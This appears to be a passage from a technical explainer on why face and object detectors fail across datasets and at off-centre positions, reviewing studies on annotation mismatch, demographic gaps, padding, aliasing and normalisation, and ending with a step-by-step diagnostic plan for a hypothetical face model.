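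Some of the loss came from the background images, which do not contain the object. Torralba and Efros tested each detector twice on its own dataset's cars, first with backgrounds from the same dataset and then with an equal number drawn from all six datasets. The score fell from 67.6 to 53.8 for SUN09, from 62.4 to 51.3 for LabelMe and from 56.3 to 47.1 for PASCAL VOC. The cars were the same in both tests, so the detectors must have mistaken unfamiliar backgrounds for cars. ImageNet's detector did not lose accuracy, which the researchers attribute to its more varied backgrounds. The hypothetical face model could likewise produce more false alarms on a new collection that contained the same faces.

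The researchers also calculated how useful training images from one dataset are for a test on another. If n images from the test's own dataset give the same AP as n/α images from another dataset, each image from the other dataset counts as α images from the test's own. On the PASCAL VOC test, a LabelMe car image counted as 0.26 of a PASCAL VOC one, so it took almost four LabelMe images to replace one from PASCAL VOC. Because AP rises slowly with more data, they estimated that a modest improvement on PASCAL VOC would take about 50,000 LabelMe car images.

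Training on a different dataset still hurts performance with modern collections. The web collections that Liu and He studied have no labels in common, so they trained networks on a task that needs none, recognising two altered versions of the same image. On each of the six collections, the network trained on that collection had the lowest loss, but the other networks' losses varied greatly. On LAION, the LAION network had a loss of 1.779, compared with 1.801 for the network trained on DataComp, which comes from the same web archive, and 2.764 for the network trained on YFCC. A network trained on an equal mixture of all six, with the same total number of images, had the lowest average loss. These losses don't measure how many faces or cars a model would miss.

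Models can score differently on a new dataset even when it was built to replicate the old one. Liu and He report that models were less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet's validation set, although both were collected by the same procedure. ObjectNet is harder still, and the ImageNet-trained networks that D'Amour and colleagues tested classified only about a quarter of its images correctly.

ObjectNet shows objects in unusual settings, but the objects need not be off-centre. A kettle on a bed can still be in the middle of the picture. Before using such a dataset to test a model for centre bias, a developer should check where objects appear in its images.

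### Detectors on everyday and driving scenes

*Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar table for Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector. The table covers COCO and Objects365, which contain many kinds of scene, and Cityscapes and BDD100K, which contain driving scenes. Each score counts only the classes that the training and test datasets share.

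| Tested on | Trained on COCO | Trained on Objects365 | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained on BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 37.6 | 28.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Objects365 | 4.6 | 19.8 | 2.0 | 10.2 |
| Cityscapes | 20.6 | 26.8 | 40.2 | 27.5 |
| BDD100K | 13.1 | 10.3 | 2.5 | 29.8 |

Parts of the paper's discussion swap the training and test sets. The table here follows the paper's column headings, which are consistent with its abstract.

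How well a detector transfers between two datasets depends on which one it was trained on. A detector trained on BDD100K scored 27.5 on Cityscapes, but one trained on Cityscapes scored only 2.5 on BDD100K. BDD100K includes night, rain and snow, which may explain the difference. Detectors trained on either driving dataset failed almost completely on COCO.

Different class names explain part of the drop in score. When Chakraborty and colleagues replaced each predicted name with the most similar name in the test dataset, scores rose by 1.2 to 3.6 points. This range is uncertain because the score for one pair (trained on Objects365, tested on BDD100K) is 13.2 in the main table but 58.0 in a second table, under the same rule. The set of shared classes also changes from pair to pair, so a drop from a detector's score on its own dataset may partly reflect which classes are scored.

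### When annotators draw boxes differently

Face datasets all label the same class, but their annotators disagree about where to draw the box. Mathias, Benenson and colleagues (2014), in *Face Detection without Bells and Whistles*, found that some boxes cover only the facial features and others cover the whole head. In side views, some annotators centred the box on the nose and others on the cheek. Datasets also differed in the smallest face they included and in whether statues' heads were labelled as faces.

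Such a difference can make a good detector look bad. Suppose that a detector outputs a box of 70 × 70 pixels around the features, and the true box is 100 × 100 pixels around the head, with the same centre. The IoU is

(70 × 70) / (100 × 100) = 0.49

The usual rule requires an IoU of at least 0.5, so a detector that draws every box this way would score zero even if it found every face. Enlarging its boxes by 30%, to 91 pixels wide, would raise the IoU to 0.83 without making the detector any better at finding faces.

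Mathias and colleagues therefore looked for the single shift and change of scale that made each detector's boxes best fit a dataset's annotations, and applied them to all of that detector's boxes. They also redrew inconsistent boxes in Pascal Faces, a set of 851 images, and marked difficult faces that the original annotators had missed, so that detecting one would not count as a false alarm.

Faces close to the minimum size caused another problem. If the test covers faces of at least 30 pixels, a detector might draw a 29-pixel box around a 30-pixel face. Discarding all boxes under 30 pixels would turn this success into a miss. The researchers kept boxes down to

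√(0.5 × 30²) = 21.2 pixels

which is the smallest square box that can still have an IoU of 0.5 with a 30-pixel face. Together, these changes had a large effect on AP:

| Detector | Original annotations and rules | Revised annotations and rules |
|---|---|---|
| Structural Models | 77.1 | 83.9 |
| SquaresChnFtrs-5 | 70.2 | 85.6 |
| TSM | 68.6 | 76.4 |
| OpenCV | 55.9 | 61.1 |
| Sky Biometry | 47.3 | 68.6 |

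SquaresChnFtrs-5, trained on a different face dataset, gained 15.4 points and overtook Structural Models. A developer who saw only the original score would have blamed the detector for errors that came partly from the test. The table doesn't show how much of the gain came from moving the boxes, because the researchers changed the annotations and the treatment of small faces at the same time.

A difference in how the two datasets draw boxes could also look like an effect of face position. If faces near the edge are more often in profile, and the datasets centre profile boxes differently, the IoU will be lower there. To check for this, the developer could compare the size and centre of the predicted and true boxes in each zone of the image. If the predicted boxes near the edge are all shifted or shrunk in the same way, the detector is finding the faces but drawing the boxes differently.

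### Faces that differ in appearance

*Evaluation of Human and Machine Face Detection* (Gurkan and Suchow, 2021) tested nine detectors on 1,000 images of people whose appearance is rare in face datasets, for example because of traditional dress, tattoos, genetic disorders or injuries from accidents. Ten annotators drew a box around each face, and the median position of each side defined the true box. A detection counted as correct if its IoU with the true box was above 0.5.

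| Detector | Faces detected | Average IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | 95% | 0.81 |
| S³FD | 91% | 0.80 |
| MTCNN | 77% | 0.75 |
| RetinaFace | 65% | 0.82 |
| dlib | 65% | 0.68 |
| Google Cloud Vision | 58% | 0.55 |
| Microsoft Azure | 57% | 0.65 |
| MobileNet-SSD | 49% | 0.76 |
| Viola–Jones | 34% | 0.65 |

Individual annotators agreed with the median box 95% of the time, so most of these faces were easy for people to find. Gurkan and Suchow cropped each image to contain one face and avoided covered faces and unusual poses, which should have made detection easier. They conclude that most detectors generalise poorly to unusual appearances.

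However, the tests did not include ordinary faces cropped in the same way, so other causes are possible. Google's average IoU of 0.55 is barely above the threshold, and some of its misses may be faces it found but marked with a smaller or larger box. RetinaFace drew accurate boxes but still missed 35% of the faces, possibly because the faces were too large.

In *Are Face Detection Models Biased?*, Mittal, Thakral and colleagues (2022) support this possibility with their finding that RetinaFace did poorly on large faces in another dataset. They collected 1,200 images from the internet and labelled every face for ten attributes, including sex, skin tone, age, blur, lighting and direction. They tested four detectors on 288 of the faces. The table shows the share of faces detected at an IoU threshold of 0.6.

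| Detector | Frontal faces | Profile faces |
|---|---|---|
| DSFD | 92.7% | 80.0% |
| RetinaFace | 81.7% | 76.0% |
| MTCNN | 65.9% | 36.0% |
| BlazeFace | 53.7% | 20.0% |

BlazeFace also missed small faces, and both BlazeFace and MTCNN had trouble with black-and-white images. Comparisons between demographic groups can be misleading if the groups' images also differ in such properties.

Mittal and colleagues note that three of the detectors were trained on WIDER FACE, a collection with mostly typical poses and normal lighting, and conclude that this skew affects the detectors' performance. The skew probably contributes, but profile faces may simply be harder to detect. Choithwani and colleagues found that people are harder to recognise in profile. The profile results are also uncertain because the test contained only 25 profile faces, judging by the percentages.

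All four detectors found a larger share of women's faces than of men's. With a threshold of 0.5, RetinaFace found 90.6% of the women's faces and 85.8% of the men's. Annotators had drawn loose boxes around the faces, while RetinaFace and DSFD drew tight ones. As a result, some faces counted as missed even though they were easy for the detectors. This mismatch was a particular problem in images with several small male faces, so it could explain part of the difference between the sexes.

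Training the last layer of one of MTCNN's networks on 1,000 of the new images raised the detector's average score from 63.6% to 86.2% at a threshold of 0.6. Part of this gain may have come from learning to draw looser boxes rather than from getting better at recognising faces. Without a correction like the one by Mathias and colleagues, we can't tell from the score how much each contributed.

Neither study reports results by face position. Most faces in the images that Gurkan and Suchow cropped are probably near the middle, so a central position does not guarantee that a detector will find a face.

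### Face capture in simulated use

*Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors* (Cook, Cuffney and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of two kiosks that photograph travellers for face recognition. The kiosks were already in limited use, but the test took place in a controlled setting that imitated a busy checkpoint. The 624 volunteers used System A and then System B. Floor markers showed them where to stand.

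System B failed to get a usable picture for more than 20 times as many people as System A did. System B used a Haar cascade, a detector of the Viola–Jones type from the free software library OpenCV. The researchers measured each volunteer's skin lightness with a colour meter. With other factors held constant, the estimated failure rate rose from 0.28% for the lightest skin in the group to 24.34% for the darkest. Glasses, head coverings and older age also made failures more likely.

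To test whether the detector was responsible, Cook and colleagues ran OpenCV's Haar cascade on the pictures from System A. The failure rates and the differences between groups were similar to those of System B, even though a different kiosk had taken the pictures. dlib's detector also had problems with some groups, while a newer neural network did better.

The researchers had also taken a controlled portrait of each volunteer in front of a grey background, without glasses or head coverings. The OpenCV and dlib detectors had no such difficulties with these portraits. The comparison isolates the effect of the pictures, because the people and the detectors were the same. A developer who tested the detectors only on the portraits would have had no warning of the failures.

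The portraits and the kiosk pictures differed in several ways, including background, accessories and probably lighting, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered most. Face position is unlikely to be the main cause, because a Haar cascade scans the whole picture and the markers limited how far people could stand to one side. Faces could still appear higher or lower depending on the volunteers' height, but the researchers do not list height among the factors that made failures more likely.

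### Dividing a drop between position and everything else

A developer can learn more from a cross-dataset test by splitting both datasets by face position. Suppose, with new invented numbers, that a detector trained on dataset A finds these shares of the faces:

| | Centred faces | Off-centre faces |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 98% | 60% |
| Dataset B | 85% | 45% |

From centred faces in A to off-centre faces in B, recall falls by 53 points. The developer can divide this drop by changing one thing at a time. If she changes position first,

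position: 98 − 60 = 38 points

everything else: 60 − 45 = 15 points

If she changes the dataset first,

everything else: 98 − 85 = 13 points

position: 85 − 45 = 40 points

Both calculations are correct. Changing position lowers the score by 38 points in dataset A and 40 in dataset B, so position's share of the drop depends on the order. Averaging the two results is one way to avoid choosing an order, and it gives 39 points for position and 14 for everything else.

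The order makes little difference here because position has a similar effect in both datasets. Suppose instead that B contains many dark photographs and the detector finds only 62% of its centred faces, while the total drop is still 53 points. Changing position first attributes 38 points to position and 15 to everything else, but changing the dataset first attributes 17 to position and 36 to everything else, so the order determines which looks like the main cause. Averaging the two orders gives 27.5 points for position and 25.5 for everything else, which hides this disagreement, so the developer should report all four recalls.

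An ordinary cross-dataset test shows none of this because it gives only an overall score for each dataset. If 97% of the faces in A and 30% of those in B are centred, as in the earlier example, the recalls in the first table give overall scores of 96.9% and 57.0%. This drop of 39.9 points is smaller than the 53-point gap between centred faces in A and off-centre faces in B because both datasets contain some faces of each kind. The different mix of positions accounts for 25.5 points of the drop if we use the recalls from A, or 26.8 if we use those from B.

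These calculations need enough faces in every cell of the table. With the developer's 40 or so off-centre test faces, a recall of 60% has a standard error of almost 8 percentage points, so she could not tell whether an off-centre position lowers recall more in A or in B.

The 38 points also include the effect of any differences in appearance between centred and off-centre faces. Cropping each large photograph twice, as suggested earlier, would remove most of these differences and give her equal numbers of centred and off-centre faces from each dataset.

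## Changes to data, network and test that narrow the gap

Cropping the same photograph in two different ways can show that a face's position lowers a model's score, but not why. To find out, a developer can remove a suspected cause and measure again. If the gap closes and the remedy changed nothing else, that cause becomes more likely, but most remedies do change something else.

### Shifted training images and circular padding

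Szabó and Horváth tried two remedies for the loss of accuracy on objects at the edge of an image. In one, they randomly shifted the training images by up to a quarter of their width and height, wrapping the pixels around to the opposite side. In the other, they left the images unchanged and replaced zero padding with circular padding. They tested the networks on the ordinary ImageNet test set and on 100 images they had shifted by hand until the object was at the edge.

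| Network | Version | Ordinary images | Objects at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Original | 70.8% | 7% |
| | Shifted training images | 66.4% | 62% |
| | Circular padding | 70.6% | 66% |
| ResNet-50 | Original | 72.1% | 5% |
| | Shifted training images | 66.75% | 61% |
| | Circular padding | 71.8% | 65% |
| DenseNet-121 | Original | 75.1% | 3% |
| | Shifted training images | 69.3% | 66% |
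| | Circular padding | 74.2% | 68% |

Shifting the training images and using circular padding each raised accuracy at the edge from under 10% to over 60%. Shifting lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 4 to 6 points, possibly because some shifts cut the object in half. Circular padding lowered it by less than 1 point.

The only change tested on the detector Mask R-CNN was shifting the training images. The table shows its average precision (AP) on COCO for boxes and object outlines.

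| Task | Training images | Ordinary test images | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | Ordinary | 33.6 | 15.6 |
| | Shifted | 31.7 | 28.4 |
| Outlines | Ordinary | 31.4 | 17.4 |
| | Shifted | 29.4 | 25.3 |

The 100 ImageNet pictures cover only ten classes, and a score of 65% on them has a standard error of about 5 points. That error is small compared with a rise from 5% to 65%, but too large to show which remedy works better. The two columns of the ImageNet table also come from different pictures, so the difference between 71.8% and 65% doesn't measure how much accuracy the circular ResNet-50 lost at the edge.

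A bigger problem is that the test favours circular padding, which in effect joins the ends of each row of pixels into a ring. A wrap-around shift only rotates the ring, and every output of the filter rotates with it, including those at the ends, so the global average stays the same. Apart from the effect of strides, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 with circular padding must therefore give a shifted image the same answer as the original, and the test could hardly have shown a border effect in them.

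*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) pairs circular padding with wrap-around shifts to exclude border effects, so that any remaining errors come from subsampling. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, did the same for small images. For ImageNet, he took shifted crops from larger images, which is closer to ordinary use.

VGG-16 is a partial exception because its final layers have separate weights for each position, so circular padding does not make its output independent of position. It still scored 66% with circular padding, which means untrained weights in the final layers are unlikely to explain the original network's 7%. The main remaining explanations are zero padding and the seam in the shifted images.

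### Training on more varied positions

The developer of the face model could avoid seams by cropping her portraits off-centre, but this works only for small faces. If a face is in the middle of a portrait, a crop that starts at the left edge and is 5/9 as wide as the portrait puts the centre of the face at 90% of the crop's width. The crop also makes the face 1.8 times as wide relative to the frame, so the face fits only if it is narrower than a ninth of the portrait, and most faces in portraits are wider. She would do better to paste shrunken portraits into wider scenes, or to photograph people at the sides of rooms. If she pastes, she should alter the photographs without faces in the same way, because otherwise traces of pasting would predict the label.

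*CaPtain* (2026) describes vision-language models that learned to control a robot without such variety. In their simulated training tasks, each object was always in nearly the same place, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 cm. The models learned to give an object's coordinates from the task alone, and replacing the camera image did not change the likelihood of the predicted coordinates.

The researchers then raised the standard deviation to about 15 cm, mixed the tasks, and varied the lighting, camera angle and materials. After that, the models located objects from the image. Because all these things changed at once, the result does not show how much the wider range of positions contributed. The image-replacement test would also work for the face model. If its box stays near the middle whatever the photograph shows, the model has learned the average position of a face instead of how to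 find one.

*Point What You Mean* (2025) tested two kinds of augmentation on a robot that handles objects marked in an image, and each helped only with the kind of change it imitated. Training without random shifts of the marking box made the robot much worse at a task in which a tray of eggs moved by up to 10 cm, but did not affect its performance on unfamiliar objects. Training without CutMix, which mixes parts of different pictures, made it worse on unfamiliar objects but did not affect the egg-tray task.

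By contrast, Fatima and colleagues suspect that CutMix makes ImageNet classifiers rely more on backgrounds. The difference may come from the task, since a robot has to act on one marked object and gains little from identifying the background.

### More training signal near the border

Zheng and colleagues left the photographs unchanged and gave the detector more positive examples near the border. In place of a fixed IoU threshold t for anchors, they used

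IoU ≥ t − γ × α(x, y)

α(x, y) = 2 × the larger of |x − W/2| / W and |y − H/2| / H

where (x, y) is the centre of the anchor, and W and H are the width and height of the image. The weight α rises from 0 at the centre to 1 at the border, and γ sets how much the rule relaxes. If t is 0.5 and γ is 0.1, an anchor in the middle needs an IoU of 0.5 and one at the border needs 0.4. An anchor at 85% of the width and 60% of the height has an α of 0.7, so it needs 0.43.

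The table shows GFocal's zone precision in the border ring and the central zone before and after the change. The first row comes from the group's earlier paper and the others from its later one.

| Dataset | Border before | Border after | Centre before | Centre after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face masks, earlier paper | 55.3 | 57.9 | 66.8 | 65.0 |
| Face masks | 60.4 | 60.6 | 70.9 | 69.8 |
| PASCAL VOC | 34.3 | 37.6 | 56.1 | 55.4 |
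| COCO | 31.1 | 31.2 | 43.8 | 42.9 |
| Fruit | 60.8 | 65.7 | 83.8 | 82.7 |
| Helmets | 45.9 | 45.9 | 47.8 | 47.9 |

For face masks, the gap shrank from 11.5 to 7.1 points in the earlier paper, but only from 10.5 to 9.2 in the later one, mostly because the centre got worse. The border score before the change differs by 5 points between the papers, more than the remedy gained in either, so the evidence that the remedy helps with faces is weak. The evidence is better for PASCAL VOC and fruit, where the border gained 3 to 5 points and the centre lost about 1.

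In a control experiment on PASCAL VOC, the researchers lowered the threshold by 0.2 everywhere, and the border score fell from 31.5 to 31.1. When they instead lowered it progressively more towards the border, the score rose to 33.9. This supports the idea behind the remedy, since extra positive examples helped the border only when they were concentrated there.

Even so, the change closed less than a fifth of the PASCAL VOC gap in the later paper. It reuses the same few border objects, so it cannot make up for kinds of object missing from the border. A related method, which multiplies the training loss by 1 + γα, helped DINO, a transformer detector, even less. Zheng and colleagues report a rise from 47.1 to 47.4 at the border, and suggest that the effect was small because such detectors learn from only one positive example per object.

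### Blurring before subsampling

Blurring feature maps before subsampling them addresses aliasing, a network's sensitivity to how an object lines up with the sampling grid. Zhang tested the effect of blurring with a VGG network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel pictures in ten classes. He measured agreement, which is how often the network gives the same answer for two random shifts of a picture. He used circular padding and wrap-around shifts so that the border did not affect the results.

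| Training | Blur | Accuracy, unshifted | Accuracy, shifted | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without shifts | None | 91.6% | 87.4% | 88.1% |
| | Strongest | 93.0% | 93.0% | 98.1% |
| With shifts | None | 93.4% | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| | Strongest | 93.2% | 93.2% | 98.8% |

Without blurring or training on shifted pictures, accuracy fell by 4 points when pictures were shifted. Blurring alone removed this loss, which is good evidence that aliasing caused it. Training on shifted pictures also removed it.

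For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, blurring raised agreement by up to 2.1 points and accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points. It adds no weights to train and needs little extra computation. But it may help the face model least on off-centre faces, because they are unlike its training images. Azulay and Weiss found that a one-pixel shift still changed a blurred network's answer up to 20% of the time on pictures unlike those in training.

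*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* avoids the problem in another way, by choosing which grid to keep based on the values in the map. In the earlier example with two ones in a row of eight, taking the larger of each value and its right-hand neighbour gives 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0. Keeping every second value leaves either 0 1 0 0 or 1 1 0 0, depending on the starting position, and the method keeps the one with the larger values, 1 1 0 0. After a shift by one, the same rule gives 0 1 1 0. The pattern and its average are unchanged, so global pooling gives the same result. This is exact only if nothing is lost at the border.

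Neither method would do much for a model that misses faces everywhere outside the middle third of the frame.

### Scanning and other changes at test time

Scanning deals with large displacements without retraining. Suppose the developer's model reliably finds faces centred in the middle third of its input. She could cut each living-room photograph into overlapping windows half as wide and half as high as the photograph, each shifted by a third of a window from the last. That makes four positions in each direction, or 16 windows. However, faces centred in the outer sixth of the photograph on any side would never be in the middle third of a window. To reach them, she would have to add a border around the photograph, which would raise the number of windows to 36.

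The model would then need 36 times as much computation. If it raised a false alarm in 1% of windows without a face, and these errors were independent, it would raise at least one in 30% of photographs without a face. Averaging the windows' outputs instead of taking the highest would not solve this. If the window containing a face gave 0.95 and the other 35 gave 0.02, the average would be only 0.05.

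Averaging over crops makes more sense when the shifts are small and every crop contains the face. Even then, the network needs training on such shifts, since averaging helped the AFFACT network but not the one trained only on aligned faces.

A developer can also make a convolutional network scan inside its own layers by removing the strides and spacing out the filter weights to match. Zhang notes that this restores equivariance but takes much more computation and memory. In a network that halves the width and height of its feature maps five times, the last map would have 1,024 times as many cells.

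Chew and colleagues tried a different change at test time, using a detector to find objects and drawing red boxes around them before passing the image to CLIP. For the four models they also tested on GRID, this reduced the average gap on What'sUp from 36 to 26 points. Most of this reduction came from a 7-point fall in accuracy on central objects, as accuracy on off-centre objects rose by only 3 points. On GRID, where only position differs, the gap grew from 3.4 to 4.8 points, which may be because the boxes covered part of the tiny pictures. The result also fits the earlier conclusion that position explains little of the What'sUp gap.

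### New normalisation statistics

Many convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each feature map by its mean μ and standard deviation σ:

normalised value = (value − μ) / σ

After training, the network normally keeps using the μ and σ of its training images, which can be wrong for new ones. Suppose a map has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on portraits, so a face response of 4 becomes (4 − 2) / 1 = 2. If all responses are half as strong in dim photographs, the same face gives (2 − 2) / 1 = 0, the same as an average response in a portrait. Using the dim photographs' own mean of 1 and standard deviation of 0.5 gives (2 − 1) / 0.5 = 2 again.

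Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, re-estimated these statistics on ImageNet pictures damaged by artificial noise, blur and other effects. A ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7% when they used all 50,000 pictures with the same damage, and to 48.6% when they used only eight at a time. No more than 32 to 64 pictures were enough for most of the gain. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, independently report a rise from 39.2% to 48.7%.

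With few pictures, the new estimates are unreliable, so Schneider and colleagues mixed them with the old ones:

μ = N / (N + n) × training mean + n / (N + n) × new mean

Here n is the number of new pictures, and N sets how much the old mean counts. The variances are mixed in the same way. With N = 16, even a single new picture improved the result.

The method needs no labels or retraining, but the new pictures must all differ from the training images in the same way. On a shuffled mix of different kinds of damage, it barely reduced the error, from 61.1% to 60.9%. On ObjectNet, it reduced the error from 78.2% to 76.0%. The method also works only for networks with batch normalisation, and the network's answer for one photograph can depend on which others the developer processes with it.

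Replacing the normalisation statistics should barely reduce errors caused by a face's position. The mean and standard deviation are computed over all positions in the feature map, so moving a face rearranges the values but barely changes either statistic. If new statistics close much of the living-room gap, the cause is probably lighting, blur or another property that the photographs share.

### Larger and more varied pretraining data

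Broad pretraining can make this correction unnecessary. Schneider and colleagues measured corruption error relative to that of an older network. Re-estimating the statistics of a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet lowered this error from 66.6 to 56.7. When the same network was pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, re-estimation lowered the error only from 51.7 to 51.6.

It is less clear whether such models can handle changes that are new to them. *LAION-C* (2025) points out that models trained on web-scale data now score near the maximum on older robustness tests, but may have seen similar distortions in training. Its six new kinds of distortion were hard for current models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, although the best models matched or beat the best human participants.

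More data of the same kind may add little. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) lists average failure rates on damaged ImageNet pictures. For a small CLIP model, the rate was 38.4% after training on 400 million images from LAION and 37.5% after training on 2 billion. For a larger CLIP model, the rate ranged from 21.7% to 28.9% depending on which image collection it was trained on, so the choice of images may matter more than their number.

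*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that 14 of the 15 models most accurate on unfamiliar kinds of image were trained on both images and text. The best of them scored 0.87, compared with 0.79 for the best model trained only on a large set of images. The researchers infer that language helps, but the best models of each type can also differ in architecture and training images.

Pretraining can raise a network's score on shifted images mostly by making it better on all images, which leaves the gap almost as wide. In *nnFoundation* (2026), pretraining on a large and varied set of medical scans raised the score under realistic changes of source from 70.4 to 74.9, where the score measures how well predicted outlines overlap with the true ones. The network trained from scratch kept 87.4% of its usual score and the pretrained one kept 88.8%, which implies that the drop shrank only from about 10 points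 to about 9.5.

The evidence for position is mixed. Every CLIP-type model had a gap on What'sUp. Raising the input resolution to 336 pixels reduced the gap for one model (from 34.5 to 30.0 points) but increased it for another (from 53.5 to 56.0).

*What DINO saw* (2026) is more encouraging. It compares DINOv2 with a version whose only information about position is the distances between patches, measured as if opposite edges of the image were joined. The researchers trained a simple layer to segment images from each model's features, then shifted the images so that anything pushed off one edge reappeared at the opposite edge. The modified version scored 0.769 before and after the shift, as its design should ensure, but ordinary DINOv2 fell only from 0.762 to 0.760. The researchers think the layer had learned to ignore information about position, and they expect this whenever it has enough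 training data. With little data, position could still affect the result.

A developer can also undo the benefit of broad pretraining by training further on images with nearly fixed layouts. The robot models in *CaPtain* started from a vision-language model that could find objects in an image, and lost this ability during such training. Starting the face model from broadly pretrained weights is sensible, but the faces the developer adds still need to vary in position. None of these studies changed only the pretraining data and then measured accuracy by position, so they don't show how much broader pretraining data would help with off-centre faces.

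### Finding the fault in the face model

To decide which remedy to try, the developer could collect 200 complete faces from large living-room photographs, with plenty of scenery around each one. She first checks that her model and the annotators draw boxes the same way. Then she crops a window around each face so that the face is centred and about as large as in her portraits. If the model finds nearly all of these faces, position or size probably causes the failures. If it misses many, she should look at the background and image quality first.

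From this starting point, she changes one thing at a time:

| Suspected cause | Test | Remedy if the test confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Move the window so that the same face, at the same size, is near each edge in turn | More off-centre faces in training, or scanning |
| Size | Crop a larger window, so that the face is smaller after resizing | Smaller faces in training, a higher resolution, or scanning at several scales |
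| Background | Paste the face onto a portrait background, and also back onto its own | More varied scenes in training, with and without faces |
| Image quality | Re-estimate the normalisation statistics on 64 unlabelled living-room photographs | Keep the new statistics, or train on darkened and blurred copies |

The position and size tests each confirm a cause if the model finds fewer faces. The other two each confirm a cause if it finds more. The background test compares the result with that for the same face pasted back onto its own background. If her model has no batch normalisation, she can darken and blur her portraits to match the living rooms and see whether the model starts to miss faces.

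A smaller face also has less detail. To separate the effects of size and detail, a developer can shrink the cropped image and enlarge it again, which removes detail but leaves the face at its original size. If the model then misses as many faces as it did in the size test, the developer should raise the resolution before adding small faces to the training data.

If position is the cause, the next step is to test more positions, because the pattern of errors across the frame can reveal the mechanism. The remedy for aliasing is blurring, for border effects it is different padding, and for untrained positions it is more training faces in those places.

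Each face appears in both versions of the test, so only faces whose result changes affect the difference in score. Suppose that, of 200 faces, the model finds 20 only in the middle and 8 only near the edge. Moving the faces from the middle to the edge then lowers the score by 12 / 200 = 6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.6, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

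She should also combine the changes, since one may matter only together with another. With invented numbers, the model might find these shares of the faces:

| | In the middle | Near the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Large face | 95% | 93% |
| Small face | 60% | 35% |

Testing position with only large faces would show a loss of just 2 points, but the loss for small faces is 25. The training set would need added small faces near the edge, because adding only large off-centre faces and small centred ones would leave out the combination the model handles worst.

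After retraining, she should repeat the tests on new living-room photographs and on her original test set. She needs new photographs because the 200 faces helped her choose the remedy, so the new model's score on them is likely to be too high. The original test set would show whether the remedy had made the model worse at finding centred faces.
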